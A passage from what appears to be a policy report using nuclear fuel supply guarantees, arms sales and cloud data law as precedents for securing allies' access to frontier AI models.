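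Officials on both sides also have careers, budgets and engineering plans that depend on the arrangement. The two navies designed a common missile compartment for their next submarines. Such ties presumably help, because an American official who wanted to stop supply would meet colleagues who could explain how this would harm the US Navy. Similar ties did not save the wartime partnership in 1946. British scientists had worked inside the American laboratories, but the people who understood the partnership did not write the law that ended it.

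Luck is harder to rule out. No American president since 1963 seems to have had a strong security reason to deny Britain its missiles, so the temptation in the earlier calculation has stayed small and the promise has never had a severe test. Historians describe a milder test in 1973, when Henry Kissinger briefly cut off some intelligence to London in a dispute over European policy, while the Polaris force remained on patrol. In that dispute, intelligence sharing, a continuing service, proved easier to interrupt than the missiles.

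These episodes suggest that Washington had a reason to continue because both sides benefited, and that it would have gained little from a sudden stop because Britain already had the missiles. But this judgement rests on a single relationship, which people study because it lasted. The relationship also started from unusual conditions. Britain already had its own warheads, and the missiles it bought posed no threat to the United States. A frontier model that can break into American networks would give the supplier more to worry about, even if the customer were the same ally.

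### A place in the queue

Suppliers also fail to deliver on time when they put their own forces or a more urgent customer first. Switzerland ordered five Patriot air-defence systems in 2022. In July 2025 the United States told Switzerland that they would arrive late because Ukraine needed such systems sooner. The United States did not cancel the order, and because the contract promised only "best efforts", it needed little justification for the delay.

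Security-of-supply arrangements are meant to reduce this risk. The Pentagon has signed them with about twenty governments, including Britain, Japan and India. They build on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the US government to put a priority rating on an order. An American company that receives a rated order must normally accept it and schedule it ahead of unrated work. A partner government that needs, say, engine parts from an American factory can ask the Pentagon to support a rating for its order, but the Pentagon must first agree that this serves American national defence. In return, the partner asks its own companies to give similar priority to American orders, usually through a voluntary code of conduct.

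The arrangements do not legally bind the governments. A rating does bind the company, but the recipient cannot issue one, and the Pentagon can refuse to or can give its own order a higher rating. The recipient gets a known office to call and an established procedure, which is more than Britain had when it lobbied for access to Fable. That could help in a shortage of computing power, when a willing supplier has to choose between customers, but not if the supplier had decided to cut the recipient off.

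### A submarine sale with a condition

Australia has a more formal promise, but Congress attached conditions that allow the United States to withhold delivery. Under AUKUS, the 2021 security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, Australia plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. Congress authorised the sale in December 2023. At least 270 days before a transfer, the president must certify to Congress that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities and is consistent with American foreign policy and national security interests. He must also certify that the United States is investing enough to meet both countries' needs, and that Australia is ready to operate the vessel.

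The condition about American capabilities could easily matter. US shipyards have recently completed about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year. The Navy wants two a year for itself and estimates that the shipyards must build about 2.3 to also replace those it sells to Australia. If they are still well short of that in the early 2030s, even a president who valued the alliance might be unable to certify honestly that the condition had been met.

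Congress had a reasonable case for the rule. A submarine takes years to build, and a president who sold one during a shortage could leave the US Navy weaker in a war that Australia would also want it to win. The rule also gives Australia better information than Anthropic's customers had. Australia knows the main test years ahead, can follow the shipyards' output, and should learn of a refusal before the planned handover.

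Australia has tried to make the test easier to pass by pledging 3 billion US dollars to expand American submarine production. The money is a sunk cost for Australia, and it strengthens American shipyards whether or not Australia ever gets a submarine. The certification rule contains no matching penalty for the United States. A president who declined to certify would break no law, and the rule would not entitle Australia to a refund.

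## Reactor fuel for India: a broken promise and its replacement

In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel an Indian power station for 30 years, but in 1978 Congress added a condition that India refused to meet. India had no warning of that condition when it made the agreement, whereas Australia can read the conditions that Congress has put on its submarines.

### Why the station needed American fuel

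Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily enough to keep a reactor running. Reactors that slow neutrons with heavy water or graphite can run on natural uranium. The two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, use ordinary water, which absorbs more neutrons, so they need uranium enriched to two or three per cent uranium-235. India could not use its own uranium there without an enrichment plant. Few countries could enrich uranium in the 1960s, and the United States was by far the largest seller.

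India had also considered buying from France, which offered reactors without safeguards, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a history of Indo-French nuclear relations. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone diverts material to weapons. India chose the American reactors, which came with safeguards, because the United States offered a better loan.

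*International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record of hearings in Congress, contains the text of the agreement. Under the agreement, the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur required, up to a total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. American officials described it as their first long-term assurance of fuel to a foreign operator, and said such assurances would let other countries plan their nuclear programmes on a reliable basis.

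In return, India accepted safeguards and promised not to use the fuel or equipment for any military purpose. It also agreed to run the station only on American fuel and material the station itself produced. It could store one full reactor loading, plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. India had therefore given up a second supplier and a large stockpile, the two things that would have helped it most later.

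### Congress changes the terms

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the reactor probably contained some American heavy water. India didn't use any Tarapur fuel in the device.

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. After a grace period, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could receive American fuel only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards to all its peaceful nuclear activities. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but not into several plants it had built itself. It said it would open those when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

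Carter's officials had argued against imposing this condition unilaterally, especially on countries that had invested in reactors expecting American fuel. As a compromise, Congress kept the condition but added the grace period and let the president override a licence refusal unless both houses objected, according to a State Department legal memorandum printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980).

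In September 1978 and August 1979, an exporter applied for two licences covering 38 tons of fuel for Tarapur. Both applications met the grace period's filing deadline of 10 September 1979, but the condition also applied to exports that "would occur" after 10 March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses such exports, took this to cover anything not yet shipped by that date, and in May 1980 it declined to issue the licences. The State Department replied that Congress had only meant to stop exporters from filing early to evade the law, and that the American government was to blame for the delay.

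Carter authorised both shipments on 19 June 1980. The House voted 298 to 98 to block them, but the Senate sided with him by 48 votes to 46. That was enough, because both houses had to vote against the shipments to stop them.

Twenty-one months passed between the first application and President Carter's signature, even though he wanted to supply the fuel and his lawyers thought it legal. Tarapur was already running below capacity in September 1978 to save fuel, and by August 1979 it had almost no fresh fuel left. An access agreement that covered only a formal cut-off would not protect against harm from this kind of delay.

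The wartime atomic agreement with Britain was secret, but a congressional committee had the 1963 agreement with India for the required 30 days before it took effect. A later Congress could still override the executive's promise, and India had little hope of enforcing it in American courts, which follow a later statute over an earlier treaty.

### Who broke the bargain?

India argued that the United States had promised fuel for the station's life and could not add conditions afterwards. If the fuel stopped, India would no longer consider itself bound by its side of the agreement. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, gave this argument some support when he told the Senate that, as far as Washington knew, India had met all its other obligations under the agreement.

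Senators John Glenn and Abraham Ribicoff thought India had forfeited any claim to special treatment. Glenn said that the United States had told India in 1970 that American material must not go into any nuclear explosive, and that India had ignored this. Both senators also worried that if Congress exempted India in the new law's first real test, it would struggle to refuse any other country.

India had the better argument about the 1963 agreement itself. The agreement let the United States suspend supply if India broke its guarantees about Tarapur and failed to put things right, and nobody showed that it had. The senators had good reason to distrust India because of its conduct with different material under different understandings, but a respectable security reason does not release a supplier from its promise.

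India also had some leverage, because Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that the plutonium was "a kind of hostage" and that India was in effect blackmailing the United States. State Department officials feared that if supply ended, India would extract the plutonium, withdraw the station from safeguards, or both. That risk gave Carter a security reason to keep the promise.

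Nobody had intended the spent fuel to serve as a pledged asset, though, and it was obviously flawed as one because each new delivery would eventually add to the plutonium, giving Congress another reason to stop deliveries. Rowen added that American control over the material would lapse in 1993 anyway. A customer with hosted access to a frontier model holds no asset comparable to the spent fuel.

### France takes over

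The dispute continued after Carter's shipment. In 1981 NZPA's *U.S. ‘has cut Indian N-link’*, citing an Indian newspaper, reported that an aide to President Reagan had told India that the United States had decided unilaterally to end the agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India agree to end row over A-fuel supply* reported that Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi reached a settlement in July 1982, with the details still to be worked out. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that the Americans had proposed France as a substitute supplier.

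France accepted in November, a few hours before President Mitterrand arrived in India hoping to sell fighter jets. The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals* attributes the delay to French demands for strict safeguards. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

The arrangement suited all three governments. India got fuel without opening its other plants to inspectors, France got a customer, and the United States kept inspectors at Tarapur without asking Congress for another exception. But India had found the process uncomfortable. Jain's *Making A Mess*, an Indian editorial on the July settlement, complains that India settled with Washington before it knew whether France would agree, while Tarapur was running far below capacity.

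Washington's cooperation mattered because India had promised in 1963 to use only American fuel. Without American consent, India could have bought French fuel only by breaking that promise or by declaring the agreement dead, which would have put the safeguards in doubt and probably deterred France. A recipient of frontier models should likewise be wary of any exclusivity clause, because it could need the first supplier's consent to turn to another.

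The station still needed American parts as well. In 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz pledged to supply safety-related components if India couldn't find them elsewhere, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983) reported.

French supply lasted until October 1993, the end of the original 30 years. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) quoted Indian officials who thought France was trying to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. France had joined the treaty itself in 1992, the same year that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of exporting countries, adopted much the same condition that Congress had imposed in 1978. France had replaced the United States as India's supplier in 1982 because it did not yet follow American rules, and it stopped supplying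 fuel once it did. India then got fuel for Tarapur from China and later from Russia.

### A promise in several layers

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen nuclear trade. This required a 123 agreement, named after section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. Such an agreement is only a framework. American law has separate rules for licensing exports and for ending cooperation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) explains.

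India wanted protection against another Tarapur. The text, published in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), tries to provide it in Article 5.6, which has several layers:

- **Access to other sellers.** The United States would ask Congress to change American law and ask the NSG to change its rules, so that India could buy fuel from companies in several countries.
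- **An IAEA agreement.** It would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the agency.
- **A strategic reserve.** It would support an Indian effort to store enough fuel to guard against disruption over the reactors' lifetime.
- **A supplier group.** If supply failed anyway, the two governments would jointly convene friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore it.
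- **Corrective measures.** India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA would allow for measures to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stopped. In exchange, India would put its civilian plants under permanent safeguards.

Another article deals with the slow licensing that had hurt Tarapur. If an authority can't process an application within two months, it must give reasons on request. After a refusal, or a delay of more than four months, the other government can call for urgent consultations, which must start within 30 days. Anthropic's foreign customers would have welcomed even these limited protections in June 2026, although the cut-off lasted less than 30 days, so consultations could have started too late to help.

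### Binding or only political?

In December 2006, before the negotiators finished, the U.S. Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed the president to exempt India from the condition that had stopped fuel shipments to Tarapur. But Congress also said that India's fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", and that if American law ended nuclear exports to a country, the United States should try to prevent other suppliers from providing them instead.

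This is hard to reconcile with a promise to convene those same suppliers. State Department officials told Congress that the promise covered only disruptions that were not India's fault. In answers collected in the Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008), they said the assurances were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". On that reading, the United States would help if a mine flooded or a foreign supplier went bankrupt. But if it cut India off under American law, its stated policy would be to keep other suppliers from taking its place.

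Congress had a sensible reason for this. If India could test a weapon and then count on American help to find new fuel, the threat of a cut-off would no longer discourage a test. But the policy in the Hyde Act applies when any American law suspends the trade, as the 1978 Act did, and not only after a test.

Bush went further in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* of 10 September 2008, writing that Article 5.6 recorded "political commitments" but did not make them legally binding. The agreement was a framework and did not require any particular supply. Either side could end it on a year's notice, and could stop cooperating at once if it decided that consultations had failed. The Arms Control Association noted that Indian officials had expected a year's "cooling off" period before termination.

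India's government had told its parliament something different. Singh had said in August 2007 that the agreement reflected the detailed fuel assurances "in full", as Chellaney (2008) noted in *Bush administration’s answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal*. Indian officials maintained that the United States had to ensure fuel supplies even if it ended its own cooperation, according to Rediff's *India intrigued by Bush's statement on fuel supply* (2008). Two days after Bush's message, the foreign ministry replied that India would be guided by "the 123 Agreement alone", which would become a legal document once in force. Varadarajan (2008) reproduced the ministry's statement in *India reacts to Bush kick*.

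In *Bush signing statement on 123 leaves flaws intact*, Varadarajan (2008) argued in India's favor that all provisions of the 123 agreement should be equally legally binding. The State Department itself says that international law does not govern purely political undertakings, and Varadarajan reasoned that the 123 agreement was clearly an international agreement.

This is a fair reply to Bush, because nothing in the wording of Article 5.6 marks it as non-binding. But India would have gained little by winning the point, because the United States had promised to support, negotiate and convene, and it could do so without delivering any uranium. Each side was also to carry out the agreement in accordance with its own laws and licence requirements. In 1963 the two governments had attached similar words to the transfer of equipment but not to the sale of fuel, so the earlier promise of fuel was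 firmer.

Congress then wrote Bush and his officials' interpretation of the agreement into law in the *United States-India Nuclear Cooperation Approval and Nonproliferation Enhancement Act* (2008). Under the act, nothing in the agreement overrode the Hyde Act, and the act repeated the policy of blocking other suppliers. This time India knew beforehand how Congress interpreted the promise. It signed anyway, and the agreement took effect in December 2008.

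### Which layers would have helped in 1978?

A fuel reserve would have helped India, but a written assurance would not have, since India already had a stronger one. Each of the two disputed applications covered about 19 tons, a year's fuel for Tarapur. Five years' supply, roughly 95 tons, would have kept the plant at full power from the first application until French fuel arrived, even with no American deliveries. The United States had sold India more than 200 tons by 1980, so a reserve of 95 tons was possible. The fuel's origin would still matter, however. State Department officials told Congress in 2008 that the United States could demand the return of American fuel, including fresh fuel, after an Indian nuclear test.

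The supplier group resembles the arrangement Reagan improvised in 1982, and an agreed procedure might have gotten French fuel to India sooner. But the policy Congress adopted in the 2006 Hyde Act would have called for Reagan to try to keep France from supplying it. Bush said when he signed the act that he would treat its statements of policy as advisory, so a president could still do what Reagan did, but India would be relying on that president's goodwill.

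Neither government has defined the corrective measures. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the term probably means taking reactors out of safeguards and running them on Indian uranium. That could work for India's heavy-water reactors, but Tarapur can't burn natural uranium. The threat of doing this might still have helped India bargain, as the plutonium did in 1980.

### What has happened since

Access to other sellers is the protection that has clearly worked. The NSG waived its rule for India in September 2008. India's reactors had been running at 45% of capacity for lack of uranium, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Areva to Supply 300 Tons of Uranium to India's NPCIL*, and officials hoped that fuel from Areva, a French company, would help raise this to 90% by June 2009. In February 2009 Russia's TVEL agreed to supply more uranium, including enriched fuel for Tarapur.

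The United States kept this part of its promise at the start, by persuading the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to change their rule. It can't easily reverse that change, because the group works by consensus and France and Russia now sell to India. The supplier state in an AI access agreement could similarly waive, when it signs, any objection to the recipient buying models or chips from others.

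The promises about a future disruption remain untested. India hasn't exploded another nuclear device, and there is no public record of the two governments convening the supplier group. There has also been very little American supply to interrupt. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) found that American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India. No new American-designed power reactor has started up there since.

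Varadarajan predicted in September 2008 that India would not buy an American reactor while the fuel supply was uncertain. The outcome fits his prediction, but fuel may not be the main reason. In 2010 India passed a law that exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident, and American companies were reluctant to sell reactors on those terms.

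## Fuel banks and jointly owned enrichment plants

India negotiated a fuel reserve for its own reactors. A country with only one or two reactors may be unable to afford a reserve or to get its supplier's consent for one. It can instead rely on a stock that someone else keeps for any country in difficulty, or buy a share in the plant that makes the fuel, and governments have tried both.

### Why buyers fear a political stoppage

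Most power reactors today need low-enriched uranium containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, well above the natural share. To raise the share, plants usually turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it very fast in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so the operator passes the gas through many in turn. If the operator keeps enriching to about 90%, the same machines produce material for a bomb.

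Countries that can enrich uranium would rather sell fuel to others than see them build their own enrichment plants. But a buyer might lose its supply in an unrelated dispute. Harvey lists that fear, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, among the reasons a state might want its own plant. About a dozen proposals for assuring supply appeared after a secret Iranian enrichment plant was exposed in 2003.

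Britain proposed an "enrichment bond". Supplier states would give legally binding consent to an export in advance, and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would act as guarantor. This would have dealt directly with the commitment problem, because the supplier would have committed to the export before any quarrel began. Under other proposals, suppliers could still refuse to export, but uranium would be set aside for the buyers they refused.

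### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered the IAEA 50 million dollars from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank, if member states added 100 million and the agency's board approved. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010), the United States gave about 50 million dollars, the European Union 25 million euros, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait 10 million dollars each, and Norway 5 million dollars. The board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, after the Nuclear Threat Initiative had extended its deadline three times.

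Kazakhstan, the only volunteer at the time of the vote, became the host. The Kazakh company Kazatomprom and France's Orano delivered the uranium in late 2019 to a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The stock is 90 tonnes, enough, according to the IAEA, for one full core of a typical large reactor or three reloads. That could keep a country's only reactor running for several years, but a country with six reactors, each reloading once a year, would use it up in six months.

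The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort. A withdrawal would go through these steps:

1. The country shows that exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power reactor, and that it cannot get uranium from the market, another government or anyone else.
2. The IAEA checks the country's record. The country needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a clean finding in the agency's latest report, and no safeguards issue pending before the board.
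3. The IAEA's Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria, and keeps the board informed.
4. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. The plant prepares the cylinders and sends them by train to a facility that can start turning the gas into fuel.

The country may use the uranium only in a power reactor and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

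The recipient pays to restock the bank, so one country's emergency doesn't leave it empty for the next. The recipient also saves no money by using the bank, so it has little reason to apply while anyone else will sell to it. It is also sensible to leave the decision to one official with published criteria, because a fresh vote by 35 governments would let a supplier lobby against the country it had just cut off. But supplier states sit on the board, and a country cannot draw on the bank while the board is considering a safeguards issue about it.

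India couldn't have used such a bank when American fuel for Tarapur stopped, because the bank requires safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, the same condition Congress imposed in 1978. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* cites an American official who said India was far too advanced to need the bank. Still, a neutral stock protects a buyer only if its rules don't exclude the buyer for the same reason the supplier stopped.

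The bank also depends on other countries. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the first French shipment took four weeks by truck, ship and Russian railway, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. Russia agreed in 2015 to let uranium cross its territory to and from the bank. Once the uranium leaves the bank, a factory still has to convert it into pellets and build them into assemblies that fit the particular reactor. If the only company making those assemblies is in the country that stopped supply, the uranium alone won't keep the reactor running.

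### Reserves that stay with the supplier

Russia had its own reserve ready nine years earlier, at Angarsk in Siberia. It holds 120 tonnes, worth about $250 million when Russia and the IAEA signed the agreement. Russia pays for all its upkeep. According to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, the reserve is for states that cannot buy on the open market for political reasons.

Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* describes how a sale would work. The country pays the IAEA in advance, and Russia moves the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There the agency takes ownership, immediately passes it to the buyer, and then pays Russia. Russia's ambassador to the agency said that nobody could interfere with the Director General's decision. That may be true, but until the uranium reaches the port, it belongs to Russia and is on Russian soil. The reserve could help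 a country that the United States or France had cut off. If Russia itself were the hostile supplier, it could withhold the uranium despite its promise to the IAEA.

The American Assured Fuel Supply is larger and gives a foreign buyer less independence. In 2005 the US energy secretary set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium to be diluted into reactor fuel. This would produce about 290 tonnes, with 230 going to the reserve and the rest paying for the processing, according to a Federal Register notice (2011).

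Only an American person or company can buy from the reserve. A foreign reactor operator has to go through its American supplier, which must show that the market cannot meet the need. The supplier also needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to license Tarapur's fuel in 1980. The State Department must agree to the sale. The Energy Department must consult the Commerce and Defense departments, and it promises an answer only "within a reasonable time period". The reserve could help an ally if a foreign enrichment plant burned down, but not if Washington had decided to cut that ally off, because the officials who made that decision could also refuse the sale.

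| Reserve | Stock | Who paid for the stock | Who can release it | Price to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | Governments, the EU and a private donor | The IAEA's Director General | Full cost of restocking |
| Angarsk, Russia | 120 tonnes | Russia | Russia, at the Director General's request | Market spot price |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes | United States | The energy secretary, with the State Department's agreement | Based on market prices at delivery |

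### Has anyone used them?

The IAEA bank's host plant said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that nobody had asked the bank for uranium since it opened in December 2019. An IAEA mission in September 2025 was pleased with how the bank was working, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). Less information is available about the other two reserves, but no published account describes a withdrawal from either. The Energy Department's application form for the American reserve is valid until August 2027.

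The reserves could have gone unused because they work. A supplier that stops deliveries to force a concession gains little if the buyer can get fuel elsewhere, so it may not try. In the earlier calculation, this would lower the temptation T, but only for stoppages meant as pressure. A supplier that fears what the buyer will do with the fuel has the same reason to stop deliveries as before.

The reserves could also have gone unused because they are irrelevant. Several countries sell enriched uranium, so a buyer refused by one can go to another. The IAEA's board came close to admitting this when it approved the Angarsk reserve, noting that a well-functioning market already assured supply. World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* described a refusal by every possible source as very unlikely, and said the reserve might comfort some countries without ever being used.

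The second reading is more convincing. If the reserves deterred stoppages, there should be at least one supplier that considered a stoppage and decided against it because of a reserve, and nobody has identified one. The stocks are also too small to protect a large nuclear programme for long. Russia restricted its exports of enriched uranium to the United States in November 2024, in response to an American import ban, and three existing fuel reserves did not prevent this. That is an imperfect test, because the United States has large uranium stocks of its own and isn't eligible for the IAEA bank.

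The bank is still worthwhile as insurance, even if it is rarely used, because 150 million dollars for 20 years of cover is cheap compared with the cost of an idle reactor. But buyers of enriched uranium were already fairly safe before the bank opened because they had several sellers. Buyers of frontier models have far fewer sellers, and most of those are under one government.

### The fear of losing the right to enrich

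The bank's supporters hoped that countries with an assured supply would not build enrichment plants. Sam Nunn, the former US senator who led the project, said so openly. Some early proposals would have required recipients to give up enrichment.

Many of the intended recipients objected because they suspected that a voluntary fuel bank would be the first step towards taking away part of their right to peaceful nuclear energy, which Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls "inalienable". Eight countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against Russia's Angarsk reserve in 2009, although its terms did not require anyone to give up anything. Harvey, who thought the reserve useful, conceded that the objectors were right about the sponsors' motives.

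The IAEA responded in its 2010 plan by stating explicitly that members' rights to build or expand their own fuel production would "remain intact", and that receiving uranium from the bank would not require a country to give them up. This time nobody voted against the plan, though three of the eight earlier opponents had left the board. Of the five that remained, four abstained and Pakistan did not take part. The new wording, along with some American lobbying, seems to have persuaded them not to vote against it.

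A supplier of frontier models might well make the same offer, with generous access for allies that stop developing their own. An ally that accepted would have less to fall back on if the supplier broke its promise. The IAEA's wording is a good model for a clause that rules out such offers.

### Iran's tenth of a French plant

Owning part of an enrichment plant should give a country a stronger claim to enriched uranium than applying to a fuel bank. In the 1970s Iran bought into Eurodif, a company that France had set up in 1973 and whose other partners were Belgium, Italy and Spain. The partners would finance a plant in France and buy its output.

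The Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission 1 billion dollars in 1974, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. In 1977 Iran paid a further 180 million dollars for future enrichment, but it never received any.

Iran was the first to break the agreement. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power, and the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif and its shareholder Sofidif sued for damages in France. The case record *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* shows that they also tried to freeze the loan repayments France owed Iran. In Williamson's terms, Iran had pledged an asset to its own supplier. The loan gave the French side something to seize if Iran defaulted, but gave Iran no such protection against a French default.

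By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister went to Paris that July to settle the dispute, but French newspapers said the signing fell through when he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. France maintained that the contract had expired in 1990. The two sides settled at the end of the year, and Iran got back a total of 1.6 billion dollars, including interest on its loan. If Iran had received the whole sum at the end, its return would have been under 3% a year, over a period when American consumer prices nearly tripled.

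Iran kept its shares but could not use them to get fuel. It owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect stake of 10%. France owned the other 60% of Sofidif and another 28% of Eurodif directly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Through its majority in Sofidif, France could presumably vote 53% of Eurodif's shares, including those Iran had indirectly paid for.

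The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that under the 1991 settlement Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. This left Iran only the dividends, which France blocked in 2007 under UN sanctions.

Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich uranium itself. They leave out that Iran cancelled first, and that France had a respectable reason to refuse fuel in 1991 because it distrusted the Iranian government. But the case shows how little a shareholder can do once the host government has decided to withhold fuel. French law alone governed the plant, and Iran had no veto and no enrichment plant of its own.

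### Three governments with a veto

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment together, and their joint company became Urenco. The treaty's text, in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal share.

A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work and must decide unanimously. It approves the sites of major installations, decides on technology transfers and on exports of material and equipment outside the three countries, and can issue directives that the company must follow. The committee has no role in day-to-day operations, according to Urenco's *Governance* page. When the owners were considering a sale, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that a government cannot sell its shares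 without the others' consent.

The treaty requires the committee's unanimous approval only for exports that leave the three countries, so no partner can block a delivery to another. For customers inside the three countries, the company must use its "best endeavours" to meet every order, even if it has to build new capacity. If the customer's country covers whatever part of the extra cost the others won't pay, the company must deliver. An equivalent clause for AI would entitle a recipient to more computing capacity whenever it was willing to pay for it.

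Urenco's customers in other countries have to satisfy three governments. In the late 1970s, for example, Dutch politicians objected to a contract to supply Brazil's reactors.

The treaty has a security exception too. Disputes that the governments can't settle go to arbitration "unless any other Contracting Party objects on security grounds", so a partner that stopped supply for security reasons could also block arbitration. But the other partners would still have working plants and the knowledge to run them, since Britain and the Netherlands have had plants since the 1970s and Germany since 1985. The partner that cut them off would also risk its own share of a business that now includes a fourth plant, in the United States.

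No Urenco partner is known to have cut off another in more than 50 years. Part of the reason is that the three partners have been allies throughout, whereas Iran and France fell out badly. Eurodif also supplied its European shareholders, whose stakes gave them no more access to the technology than Iran's did. So a passive share can be enough while relations are good, but control matters when they break down, and Urenco has never had a test as severe as the Iranian revolution. The case for joint control rests more on what a hostile partner could do under each arrangement than on how Urenco and Eurodif turned out.

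Joint control also creates a serious security risk. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco in the 1970s. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for its bomb. Eurodif's partners never saw the technology, so they remained dependent on France but had nothing to leak. When Urenco wanted to build in the United States, and later to share its centrifuge business with a French company, the governments signed further treaties to extend the Almelo conditions to those ventures.

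### Storing a model is harder than storing fuel

Uranium hexafluoride can be stored for years in steel cylinders, but AI models go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, so a bank that had stored Mythos 5 would have held a superseded model by the end of the summer. To stay current, the bank would have needed a new model every few months from the same supplier whose refusal it was meant to insure against. A hospital summarising patient notes might manage with last year's model, but a government would want this year's to defend its networks against attackers who have it.

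Enriched uranium is also largely interchangeable. The IAEA bought it from a Kazakh company and a French one, and a reactor runs equally well on either supply once a factory has made it into the right fuel assemblies. But AI models differ in what they do well, so a recipient that switches models has to test its software again and retrain some of its staff.

A country that applies to a fuel bank already has a reactor, so the IAEA's bank needs little more than a guarded warehouse. A customer with hosted access to a model has no equivalent hardware, so a model bank would need enough computing capacity to replace the interrupted service. Somebody would have to pay to keep that capacity idle until a crisis, or persuade its usual users to give it up when one came.

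Weights have one advantage over uranium: they aren't used up, so a single stored copy could serve every eligible country without restocking. But they are also easy to copy, which would make a supplier hesitate to deposit them. Inspectors can count uranium cylinders, and a thief who stole one would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb. Someone who copied the weights of Mythos could leave the original in place and use the copy as soon as they had the computers to run it. Any plan to hold weights in escrow, or to develop models jointly as Urenco's partners developed centrifuges, has to address that risk.

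## The CLOUD Act and what cloud companies can promise

Kazakhstan can keep a reserve of uranium in a warehouse, but most customers of frontier models have only an account on an American company's computers. Customers of ordinary cloud services, which store files and run software on rented machines, have been in that position for years. They worry that the US government might order the company to hand over their data or to stop serving them. The United States has signed agreements with other governments about access to data, but customers have had to rely mostly on the companies' promises for protection against a cut-off.

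### How a government gets an agreement

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court was still considering the case in March 2018, when Congress made it moot by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data it controls in response to a valid American order, wherever it stores the data, as the US Department of Justice explains. To get the contents of emails and files, investigators must normally convince a judge that there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime.

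The Act also helps foreign police. American law had generally stopped American companies from giving the contents of messages to a foreign government. A detective in London who wanted emails between two Londoners had to ask the Justice Department for help, and often waited months. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains that the executive branch may now sign agreements with other countries that remove this barrier. Police in those countries can then send orders directly to American companies, and the US government does not review each one.

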